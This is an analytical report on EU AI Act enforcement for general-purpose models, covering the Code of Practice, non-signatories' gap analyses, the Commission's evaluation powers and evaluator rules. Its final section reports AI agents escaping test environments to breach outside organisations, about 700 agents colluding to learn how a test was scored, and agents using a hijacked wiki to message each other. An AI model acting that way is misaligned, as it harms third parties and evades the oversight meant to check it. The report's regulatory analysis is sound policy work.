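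Some signatories had similar doubts. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets. Anthropic was more positive and said the Code was consistent with its own views on transparency and safety. Companies also had a practical reason to sign. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that observers expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Commission did make signing the easier option, but Meta declined, so the US government's accusation that the Commission forced American companies to sign goes too far.

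The European Commission (2026) lists Meta among the signatories of a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, in the section for providers. xAI is not on that list. Meta said it wanted labelling rules that were practical and did not add needless regulatory complexity, according to Bug.hr's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*. Meta's decision to sign suggests that it judges each code on its content, although the labelling code does not affect how Meta tests its models.

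### What a signature is worth in law

Article 53(4), on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, and Article 55(2), which activeMind.legal reproduces, give providers the same three routes to compliance.

| Route | What the provider has to show | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard (none exists yet for models) | That it meets the standard | Presumption of conformity with the duties the standard covers |
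| Code of Practice | That it follows the Code | It may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption |
| Alternative adequate means | What it does instead, and why this fulfils each duty | The Commission assesses the measures on their merits |

Under the Act, only standards carry a "presumption of compliance", although UGGC Avocats writes that signatories of the Code benefit from one. Suppose a future standard prescribed 500 hacking tasks, and Aldine, the invented company, ran them correctly. The AI Office would have to start by assuming that Aldine had met the part of Article 55 that the standard covers. If Aldine ran the same tasks under the Code, it could present them as evidence, but the AI Office could still conclude that the tasks no longer reflected the state of the art.

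In practice, the difference may be smaller than this suggests, because the Commission would find it awkward to fine a company for following commitments it had assessed as adequate. The Commission and the AI Board made that assessment of the Code on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began. It covered all twelve commitments in the three chapters, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*.

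But the assessment covers the text of the Code, not the conduct of its signatories. It also may not be permanent. Under Article 56(6), as amended in July 2026, the Commission and the Board must regularly evaluate whether codes are achieving their objectives (text published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database).

The wording on alternative means of compliance is careless. It applies to providers that do not "adhere to an approved code of practice" or do not meet a harmonised standard. Read literally, the "or" would include every signatory, because no harmonised standard exists. Recital 117, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, more clearly describes alternative means as an option for providers when codes or standards are not available, or when "they choose not to rely on those".

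A signatory that ignores its commitments does not "adhere" to the Code and gains little from having signed. If Meta followed every measure in the safety chapter without signing it, the Commission could hardly reject the result as inadequate, though Meta would have to prove more of its compliance from scratch.

Signing the Code can also affect the size of a fine, because the Commission must take into account commitments made in a relevant code when it sets the amount. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum as 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €150 billion could be fined up to €4.5 billion.

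Article 101 does not specify how much a commitment should reduce the fine, or even require that it do so. A company that signed and tried to comply deserves some credit, but one that signed to gain trust and then skipped its tests might deserve less than a company that never signed. xAI's signature would presumably help in a case about testing but not in one about copyright.

### xAI: one chapter signed, two to replace

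Under Article 55, xAI is in the same position as OpenAI. For Article 53, it has to demonstrate alternative adequate means.

Documentation is the easy part of compliance, because Annexes XI and XII prescribe the content but not the form. xAI can replace the Code's Model Documentation Form with its own document if it includes everything the annexes require. For the public summary of training content, however, xAI must use the Commission's template, as must every other provider.

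xAI has more room to argue about copyright. Article 53 requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs. The Code's copyright chapter adds measures to prevent a model from producing infringing content, a contact point and a complaints procedure. xAI could argue that the Act does not explicitly mention any of these. That position is reasonable if xAI has a sound policy and respects opt-outs, but it would still need a way to notice when its policy fails.

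Signing the safety chapter does not prove that a company's limits are good. In the risk management framework that xAI published in August 2025, the criteria for releasing a model included answering fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, such as those about dangerous biology, and lying less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure.

The first criterion measures how well a model refuses, whereas the Code requires tiers based on what a model can do, so a highly dangerous model with good refusal training would pass. The second criterion is very lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would meet it. xAI may have set stricter tiers in the Framework it gives the AI Office, as the Code would require.

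### Meta: a gap analysis for cyber offence

In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects providers outside the Code to explain to the AI Office how they comply with the Act. It suggests a gap analysis comparing the provider's own measures with those in the Code. Where the two differ, the provider has to show that its own measure is adequate for the duty in the Act. The Commission also warns that such providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work.

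Muse Spark, which Meta launched in April 2026, is too recent for the 2027 deadline, so the duties apply immediately if Meta supplies it in the EU. Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* described it in June as not quite as powerful as the leading models. Meta could use that to contest the classification, but the Article 55 duties would apply in the meantime if the model is above the compute threshold. Assuming that it is, an analysis for cyber offence could look like this:

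| What the Code asks for | What Meta could offer | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable risk tiers, set in advance | Its own danger levels | Linking each level to a test result |
| State-of-the-art tests with strong elicitation | Internal hacking tests with safeguards off | Showing that skilled attackers would not get more out of the model |
| Qualified independent evaluators | A separate internal team, or tests by a government body | Showing that the testers are free from commercial pressure |
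| Safeguards that withstand attack | Refusal training, filters and account bans | Giving results from people who tried to defeat them |
| Protection of the weights against defined attackers | Its existing security programme | Stating which attackers it can withstand |
| A Model Report by launch | An equivalent file in its own format | Timing, if the AI Office has to ask for it |

Meta could build on its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, which describes cyber scenarios such as a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. Under the framework, Meta stops developing a model that would uniquely enable such a scenario, and does not release one that would give significant help without making the scenario possible. These rules are strict on paper, and the scenarios are quite close to those the Code requires. But Meta would need to specify a test and a score to make "significant"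 a measurable limit. The 2025 framework also covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so Meta would need to address loss of control and manipulation separately.

Suppose Meta lets the model attack a simulated corporate network 40 times, and every attempt fails. At the 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. An attacker making 50 independent attempts at that rate would have a 98% chance of getting in at least once. To show with the same confidence that such an attacker has less than a 10% chance of getting in, Meta would need about 1,420 attempts, all of them unsuccessful.

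A signatory with the same 40 attempts would have the same statistical problem and would have to account for it in its safety margin. But the signatory has already committed to a margin, while Meta would have to explain why it needs none or how large its own is.

Meta's objection that the Code goes beyond the Act has the most support on outside testing, because a recital of the Act treats internal testing as a possible alternative. Meta could therefore try to defend an analysis done without independent evaluators. This would be risky because Meta has a thin public record of outside testing. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 indicator listed no outside tests for Llama 4, and Engadget, citing *The New York Times*, reported that Meta was the only major developer that had not voluntarily given the US government models to review. Meta said at the time that it hoped to sign an agreement soon.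 If it did, US government tests could close much of the gap, provided Meta can share the results with the AI Office.

The objection is weaker for the other rows. A provider can hardly "assess and mitigate" the risk of cyberattacks without deciding which attacks it is worried about, testing for them and checking its safeguards. The Code makes these steps more specific, but the duty already existed under the Act.

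### How far companies already followed the Code

Research on existing practice also casts some doubt on the claim that the Code's requirements are excessive. In *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for passages that matched each safety and security measure in the third draft. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

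The study shows that most of the ideas in the draft were familiar to the industry. It does not show that companies carried them out, because the researchers counted a promise in a policy document as a relevant passage. They stressed that they were not judging legal compliance. They also used a draft with sixteen safety commitments, which the final text reduced to ten. The study also does not answer Meta's legal point, since a measure can be common in the industry and still go further than the Act requires.

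Meta can use such a comparison as a starting point for its gap analysis. If five competitors already do something, Meta needs a better explanation for doing it differently than if none of them do.

### Closer scrutiny in practice

One group of the first requests for information concerned safety and security. Mondaq reports that the other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The second group fits the warning in the guidelines, because the AI Office asked the companies it knew least about. The Commission has not named the recipients, so it is unclear whether Meta was among them. Arab 48 stresses that a request does not in itself establish an infringement.

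Signing the whole Code has not spared companies from scrutiny. The Commission is publicly known to have asked two providers, OpenAI and Anthropic, for more details about safety incidents, and both have signed the whole Code. The Commission evidently pays more attention to serious incidents than to whether a company has signed.

The AI Office's capacity also limits how closely it can examine companies outside the Code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports, citing a Commission official, that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. A gap analysis in a company's own format takes longer to check than a Model Report in a familiar one. If Meta submitted a long and unusual file, the AI Office would have to take experts away from other models or accept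 more of Meta's claims on trust.

The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, saw the requests first-hand. He writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". This is stricter than the Act, which requires providers outside the Code to comply with Articles 53 and 55 but not with the chapters. If the AI Office treats every departure from the Code as a gap the provider must close, Meta will have to do nearly everything a signatory does, without the benefits of having signed. Meta would then have good reason to challenge that reading in court, most likely over independent evaluators.

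## The Commission's power to test models itself

A Model Report from a signatory, or a gap analysis from a company like Meta, contains only what the provider chose to write down. Under the Act, the Commission can find out more by demanding documents or evaluating the model. It can also require the provider to change the model or take it off the EU market, and it can impose fines. All these powers began on 2 August 2026.

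### From a question to a recall

| Power | Main conditions | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents or information | The Commission needs them to assess compliance, or the Scientific Panel needs them for its tasks | 91 |
| Evaluate the model | The AI Office has consulted the AI Board, and either the provider's answers are insufficient or the aim is to investigate systemic risks | 92 |
| Require steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | Necessary and appropriate | 93(1)(a) |
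| Require risk mitigation | An evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk | 93(1)(b) |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Necessary and appropriate | 93(1)(c) |
| Fine the provider | Intent or negligence, and the provider has had a chance to respond | 101 |

The Commission's mildest power is to request information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

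The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two separate grounds for an evaluation. The first is that the provider's answers are not enough to judge whether it complies, and this applies to every general-purpose model, including those below the compute threshold. The second is an investigation of systemic risks, which applies only to systemic-risk models but does not require the Commission to have asked for information first. If the AI Office learned that criminals were using the model of Aldine, the invented company, against hospitals, it could legally consult the Board and demand access in the same week.

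Point (a) in the list of measures on the European Commission's *Article 93* page lets the Commission require a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the EU representative, but not with Article 55. If Aldine never tested its model for harmful manipulation, the Commission could fine Aldine for the breach or run the test itself, but it could not use point (a) to order Aldine to run the test. It could require mitigation under point (b) only after its own evaluation had raised a serious concern.

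By contrast, point (c), on restriction, withdrawal and recall, requires no prior evaluation. The most drastic measures therefore have the loosest conditions, although the general principle of proportionality would prevent the Commission from recalling a model for a minor paperwork failure. During a structured dialogue, a formal discussion with the AI Office, a provider can avoid an order by offering to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make the offer binding and close the matter.

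Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers designed to escalate in sequence. The Commission is likely to proceed this way, but the Act doesn't require it to take every step. Starting gently is largely the Commission's own policy. In its Q&A page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not sufficient.

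According to the European Commission's page on Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, whether a company breaches the Act, ignores a question, refuses access to its model or disobeys a measure. A company that expected a very bad test result might therefore prefer to refuse access and pay the fine. The Commission's best response would be to restrict the model anyway, which point (c) allows without an evaluation.

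Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally grow for as long as a company disobeys, but it expressly empowers the Commission to impose only fines. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

### What the Commission may ask to see

The Act mentions access through programming interfaces, source code and other "appropriate technical means". The Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted on 20 July. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). For the first eight days of enforcement, the Commission therefore had the power to evaluate models but no detailed procedure for doing so.

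Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the Commission may demand:

- access through a programming interface, as customers have;
- internal access, up to and beyond everything the provider's own employees can reach;
- the source code and the model's weights;
- the infrastructure on which the provider runs the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the state of the system while the model is working.

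The last item could help evaluate models that recognise when they are being tested. Researchers who can see a model's activations can look for the internal patterns associated with suspecting a test, suppress them and check whether the model behaves differently. None of the companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 indicator reported giving outside testers this kind of access.

The law firm CMS drew attention to the breadth of these powers in *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), when the draft was open for comment in March and April. Providers have some protection. The access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, and the Commission must specify the means, components, conditions and deadline in a formal decision. The Commission would struggle to justify demanding the weights for a simple test of whether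 Aldine's model refuses dangerous requests.

The decision can also set minimum technical requirements, such as how many requests the provider must let the Commission run at once. This number can determine whether a test is possible. Suppose the AI Office wants to repeat Aldine's 500 hacking tasks with 50 attempts each, and each attempt takes two hours. The attempts would take 50,000 hours in total, so finishing in four weeks would require about 75 copies of the model running day and night. With an ordinary customer limit of ten copies, the same test would take nearly seven months.

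The Commission may require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. If the provider could read the logs, it would learn the test questions and could train its next model on them. It might also learn which risk the AI Office was investigating and prepare its defence early.

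Turning off logging is risky because providers use the same logs to notice when a model does something dangerous. An evaluator who asks a model without safeguards to break into computers while the provider's logging is off needs its own monitoring to be at least as good as the provider's. The words "to the extent necessary" would allow a compromise in which Aldine keeps the alarms that detect an escape from the test environment but does not store the prompts.

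The list refers to access to weights but does not specify whether the Commission may take a copy away. Testing on the provider's computers would avoid creating a second copy that could be stolen, but the provider would control the test environment. In either case, providers must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation, so they may not deliberately slow the connection or supply a weakened version of the model.

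Articles 91 to 93, which cover models, do not mention searching offices or interviewing staff. Mondaq reports that the AI Office can do both under Article 75a, but only for AI systems under its exclusive supervision, which include systems built by the company that makes the underlying model. The AI Office might therefore be able to question a company's staff about its chatbot even though it has no express power to question them about the underlying model.

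### Choosing the evaluators

The Commission can carry out an evaluation with its own staff or appoint independent experts to do it. It can recruit experts through an open call, from a standing list based on such a call, or through ordinary public procurement. It can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel without a call.

The European Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider when it judges the expert's independence. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. This check is wider than the Code's rule for evaluators hired by providers, which concerns dependence on the company whose model they are testing.

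The wider check creates a practical problem because the organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models got much of it by working with the companies that make them. Suppose a laboratory tested a model for Google in June 2027 and the Commission wants it to evaluate Aldine's model that November. The Commission must take the Google contract into account because it falls within the 12 months, even though Google is Aldine's competitor. It could still appoint the laboratory if the work was small and unrelated. A flat ban would have been simpler but would have excluded many of the best candidates.

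Earlier appointments by the Commission are also a factor. This makes sense for an expert that gets most of its income from the Commission, but it would be unfortunate if the AI Office had to keep replacing evaluators just as they became good at the job.

Aldine could object to an expert in a reasoned statement. The Commission may end the appointment if the statement "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria, so a provider can't easily use objections to delay a test. Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain adequate information security throughout.

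### Urgent measures, replies and time limits

An evaluation can take weeks, so the regulation also provides for interim measures. The Commission may order them before it opens proceedings if there appears at first sight to be an infringement and the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The measures can include preventing a provider from making its model available on the market.

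Suppose that, three days after Aldine launches its model, researchers publish a reliable way around the model's filters, and hospitals start reporting attacks. Aldine has not submitted a Model Report or any other evidence that it assessed the risk. The Commission could order Aldine to stop supplying the model as an interim measure, even if the Commission had not yet evaluated it. Interim measures might even stop a launch, which matters because the Commission otherwise cannot evaluate a model until it is on the market.

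A provider would probably challenge such an order in court. The Commission based the regulation on Articles 92(6) and 101(6), which allow it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. Neither article mentions interim measures, and an implementing act is supposed to carry out a law without adding powers to it. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only explains how to do this quickly. That argument has some force, but the regulation sets no maximum duration for interim measures and does not expressly give the provider a hearing beforehand.

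Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to respond in writing, in no more than 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each. Annexes that contain only evidence do not count toward the page limit. The provider receives the documents that the findings cite, with business secrets redacted. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole unredacted file.

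Three weeks is short for a dispute about testing. If the findings relied on the Commission's own evaluation, Aldine might want to repeat it, which could easily take the four weeks the Code gives as an example. Aldine could ask for an extension before the deadline expired. The Commission would be wise to grant one, because a court may be reluctant to uphold a fine based on a test the company had no time to check.

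The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the breach is continuous or repeated, from when it ends. A request for information, a request for access, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts the five years. The Commission must impose any fine within ten years in total, plus any time the case spends before the Court of Justice.

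If Aldine gave the AI Office misleading information on 1 September 2027, for example, the Commission could fine it until September 2032. A request for documents in March 2030 would extend the deadline to March 2035, and further steps could extend it to September 2037 at the latest. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and steps to enforce payment restart that period too. A model may be on the market for only a year, so a provider needs to keep its test records well after retiring the model.

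### The requests of August 2026

The Commission used the first of these powers within a month, though sources disagree about the date. Mätzler, the lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives Monday 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mondaq's date cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told the outlet on Wednesday 26 August that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. Her statement fits Mätzler's date.

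Mätzler adds that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". It is unclear whether the companies had to answer, because "simple" has a technical meaning elsewhere in the Act. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can send two kinds of request about AI systems under its exclusive supervision: a simple request, which a company may ignore, or a request by formal decision.

There is only one kind of information request for models. Under Article 91(5), the provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. A provider that received one of the August requests about its model therefore had to answer, whatever the request was titled. This is easy to misread because Article 91(4) requires the Commission to warn about fines for bad answers but not about fines for failing to answer.

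Euractiv describes a gentler procedure, in which the Commission can fine a company that does not answer its first request only after sending a second. Articles 91 and 101 do not require a second request. Sending one would still be sensible, because the Commission must prove intent or negligence, and a company that has ignored two requests would find it hard to claim an oversight.

In its requests, the Commission required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model and how they protect the physical infrastructure. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. These questions correspond roughly to model evaluation, risk management and cybersecurity under Article 55.

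The other subject was training data and copyright. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not responded to informal questions about copyright. More than 30 companies received these questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports a similar total for all the requests combined, with recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia.

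The two groups probably overlapped. Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models received *additional* questions on Article 55, which suggests that some companies had to answer both sets. This would explain why press reports differ on whether the roughly 30 companies were asked about copyright, safety or both.

Virkkunen said some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. This gives companies a good reason to take part in informal talks. It also means that when a company receives no request, outsiders can't tell whether the AI Office was satisfied with it or was still discussing problems with it in private.

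The Commission was reviewing the replies in October, according to Arab 48. If it finds them insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 on that ground. For example, if a company replies that its outside testers had "adequate access" but does not specify which version they tested or for how long, the AI Office could ask again, or it could demand access to the model to see what a well-equipped evaluator finds. By early December, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about particular incidents, but as far as is publicly known, it had not yet used its power to evaluate a model.

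### Waiting for Claude Mythos Preview

Without these powers, the Commission could do little in the months before August. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities worried European officials, while EU institutions had to negotiate for access. At one point, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and representatives of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

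Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* notes that Anthropic offered ENISA access to the model. ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, so its findings could have reached the people who supervise Anthropic. But the offer doesn't mean ENISA tested the model, and the agency's job is to help Europe defend its networks, not to decide whether a provider has met Article 55.

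OpenAI made the Commission a more generous offer while Anthropic was still under pressure over Mythos. It gave the Commission access to a new model and presented this as a way to help protect European institutions and utilities. An agency can use such a model to find flaws in a power company's software without learning how the provider tested the model or whether its safeguards work. To learn this, the AI Office would also need the provider's own results and probably a version of the model without the usual safeguards.

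It is unclear whether or when EU evaluators tested Mythos Preview themselves. In July, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) still described Brussels as relying on negotiated access to American models such as Anthropic's. This could mean that the two sides had reached an agreement or were still negotiating. Either way, the EU depended on Anthropic's consent three months after the British institute had run its tests.

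American national security rules were only part of the EU's difficulty in getting access to models. On 12 June, Anthropic announced that it had cut access to two powerful models to comply with a US order, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). Virkkunen replied that Europe was an economic opportunity and a trusted partner. The two models may not have included Mythos Preview. Even if they did, the order came about two months after the British tests, so it can't explain why EU institutions did not get access when the British did.

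Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said before August that the Commission would make sure it received access to Anthropic's Mythos, if needed, once its powers began. Virkkunen likewise told a member of the European Parliament that access would then become mandatory where necessary. Both statements are correct for a model on the EU market. But if Anthropic gave a preview only to selected partners outside the EU, the Commission might have no right to test it.

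A provider could also face contradictory orders if the Commission demanded access to a model and the US government forbade it. Article 92 makes no exception for this. The Code does, but only for the Model Report, which a signatory may shorten if national security law requires it. The provider could argue that it had not refused access intentionally or negligently, and a court might accept this. The Commission's strongest remaining option would be to restrict the model in the EU. This would protect European users, but it would not reveal how dangerous the model was or stop criminals elsewhere from using it against European hospitals.

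### Staff, experts and test environments

The Commission can make little use of its right to test models without staff who can do the testing. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in the months before enforcement began. The official figures for July were almost the same.

On the earlier estimate, testing ten providers' new models would require eight full-time teams. At five people per team, that would occupy all 40 people and leave nobody to read Model Reports, follow up incidents or talk to companies. The AI Office must therefore select a few models and risks to test, and most providers will never have their model officially evaluated.

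Selective testing can still work. Tax authorities audit only a small share of companies, and the possibility of an audit keeps many others careful. But selective testing requires the AI Office to choose well which models to test and to carry out a demanding evaluation from time to time.

After the news about Mythos, a member of the European Parliament asked Virkkunen how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce the rules for them, according to Agence Europe. Virkkunen cited the staff figures, ENISA's support and the powers that would begin in August.

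The Commission's legal powers are broad, and Regulation 2026/1755 made them more precise. It is less clear that 40 people can use them against several companies that have far more engineers and computing power and know their own models much better than any outsider. Virkkunen's assurance in October that the EU had sufficient tools to deal with rogue AI systems does not address whether the staff can use those powers.

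The Scientific Panel is meant to make up for some of this. Its 60 independent experts advise on which models pose systemic risk and how to evaluate them, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. Arab 48 reports that the Commission plans to draw on the panel's recommendations and advises companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow. Official advice on timing would be useful, since the Code gives only an example of 20 business days.

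The panel can also send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*). After informing the Board, the Commission may then use any of its powers to look into the matter.

An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, so at least 31 of the 60 must agree. This should prevent one or two experts from setting off an investigation over a personal concern. However, getting a majority may be slow in an emergency, and most members may know little about the risk. A specialist in biological weapons, for example, would have to persuade many colleagues who work on other subjects. The AI Office can still act on the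 same information without an alert, because under Article 92 an alert is only one of the possible reasons to investigate.

Other information comes from people closer to the models. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* mentions a tool for complaints and another for whistleblowers, both with confidentiality measures. An employee who knows that a company left a bad result out of its Model Report could save the AI Office months of testing. Companies that build products on a model have a formal right to complain about its provider, and they may be the first to notice that the model does not behave as its documentation describes.

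The Commission has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford's computer science department, to support model testing and evaluation. One adviser cannot do much testing, so he could help most by deciding which tests are worth running and by recognising when a provider's method could not have detected the risk, which takes less time than repeating the experiment.

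The AI Office also needs somewhere to test models. In September, the Commission was still working on its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German news site Heise. The Commission did not specify which models it would test. Until the environments are ready, the AI Office will have to run any demanding evaluation at an outside laboratory or on the provider's own computers. If it used the provider's computers, it would depend on the provider to switch off logging as ordered and to supply the same model that customers use.

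## When a model under test reaches outside systems

Several times in 2026, the largest developers' models broke into other organisations' computers during evaluations, either because they escaped from the test environment or because nobody had closed it off properly. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act's rules on testing and incidents apply before a model is released.

### The incidents

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents had done it during an internal evaluation. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. OpenAI considered the unreleased model mainly responsible.

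In an investigation published on 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had entered the systems of three organisations during tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a harmful program from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, Anthropic's testing partner Irregular had misconfigured the tests, giving the models a real internet connection when they should have been in a simulation. Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities, so even experienced outside evaluators can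 make this mistake.

Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*, in The Brussels Times, mentions similar cases at Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot.

Two earlier cases involving OpenAI became public in September. In May, the company's agents had used RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. In the spring, its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts there, mostly to pass messages to one another.

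| Case | When it happened | Who made it public | Known effect in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| German-language wiki (OpenAI) | Spring | Outside researchers; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | A German-language site full of agents' posts |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Anthropic, 30 July | Not established |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | May | Independent security researchers, 11 September | Not established |
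| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | Customers in the EU affected |

There is little evidence of harm in the EU. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article, notes that Hugging Face operates worldwide and that the attack affected customers in the EU, but does not specify how badly. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen mentioned attacks on European, Australian and American sites when she addressed the Scientific Panel on 9 October, according to Punto Informatico. A month later, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic which incidents had occurred in Europe.

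### The exclusion for research and testing

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act if they take place before a model is on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A research model that never reaches the market therefore appears to be outside the Act under both provisions.

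Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks the legislators never imagined agents escaping from a test. He also rejected the idea that an escape could amount to putting an agent into service, which under the Act means supplying an AI system for its first use, including the provider's own use, for its intended purpose. He is surely right about this, because a provider whose model escapes has not supplied it to anyone, and attacking Hugging Face was not the model's intended purpose.

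Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, made the argument more cautiously. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market, and that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can act against a model before its release. Product law normally starts to apply when a company offers something to customers, so damage caused by a prototype car during testing would fall under other laws.

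The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this exception is a poor basis for bringing the incidents under the Act, even though Anthropic's models were connected to the real internet. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A hospital trying out a diagnostic program on consenting patients would be a typical case. Neither company meant to run a trial of this kind.

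### Arguments for applying the Act

The most convincing argument is that Article 2(8) excludes only what happens before a model reaches the market. Once a systemic-risk model is released, its provider must meet all the duties in Article 55, including when it runs new tests. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had supplied it in the EU before 11 July, the exclusion would not cover OpenAI's tests of that model.

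OpenAI could reply that the unreleased model did most of the damage. That would complicate the case, but the Commission could still ask why OpenAI's risk assessment for GPT-5.6 Sol had not foreseen that the model might join such an attack. For Anthropic, the Commission would have to compare the date of each test with the date the model involved reached the EU market.

The unreleased model may also count as part of a released one. Under the Commission's guidelines, all later training by the same provider counts as part of the same model. If OpenAI made its research model by further training a released one, the Commission would treat the two as a single model that is already on the market. This argument fails if OpenAI trained the research model from scratch. The AI Office can demand the documents that would show how it was trained.

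Another argument relies on the guidelines, under which a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and ends when the provider retires the model. The Act gives this view some support, because the duty to notify can arise before training starts and Article 55(1)(b) covers risks that stem from a model's development.

These provisions can also be read more narrowly. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab told AFP that developers must have dealt with safety risks before they put a model on the market. On this view, the provider must have the necessary tests and safeguards ready at release, and the Commission may then examine how the provider developed the model. This reading gives effect to both Article 2(8) and Article 55. But it leaves a large gap, since a company that decided not to release a dangerous model would never have any obligations for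 it, however carelessly it had tested the model.

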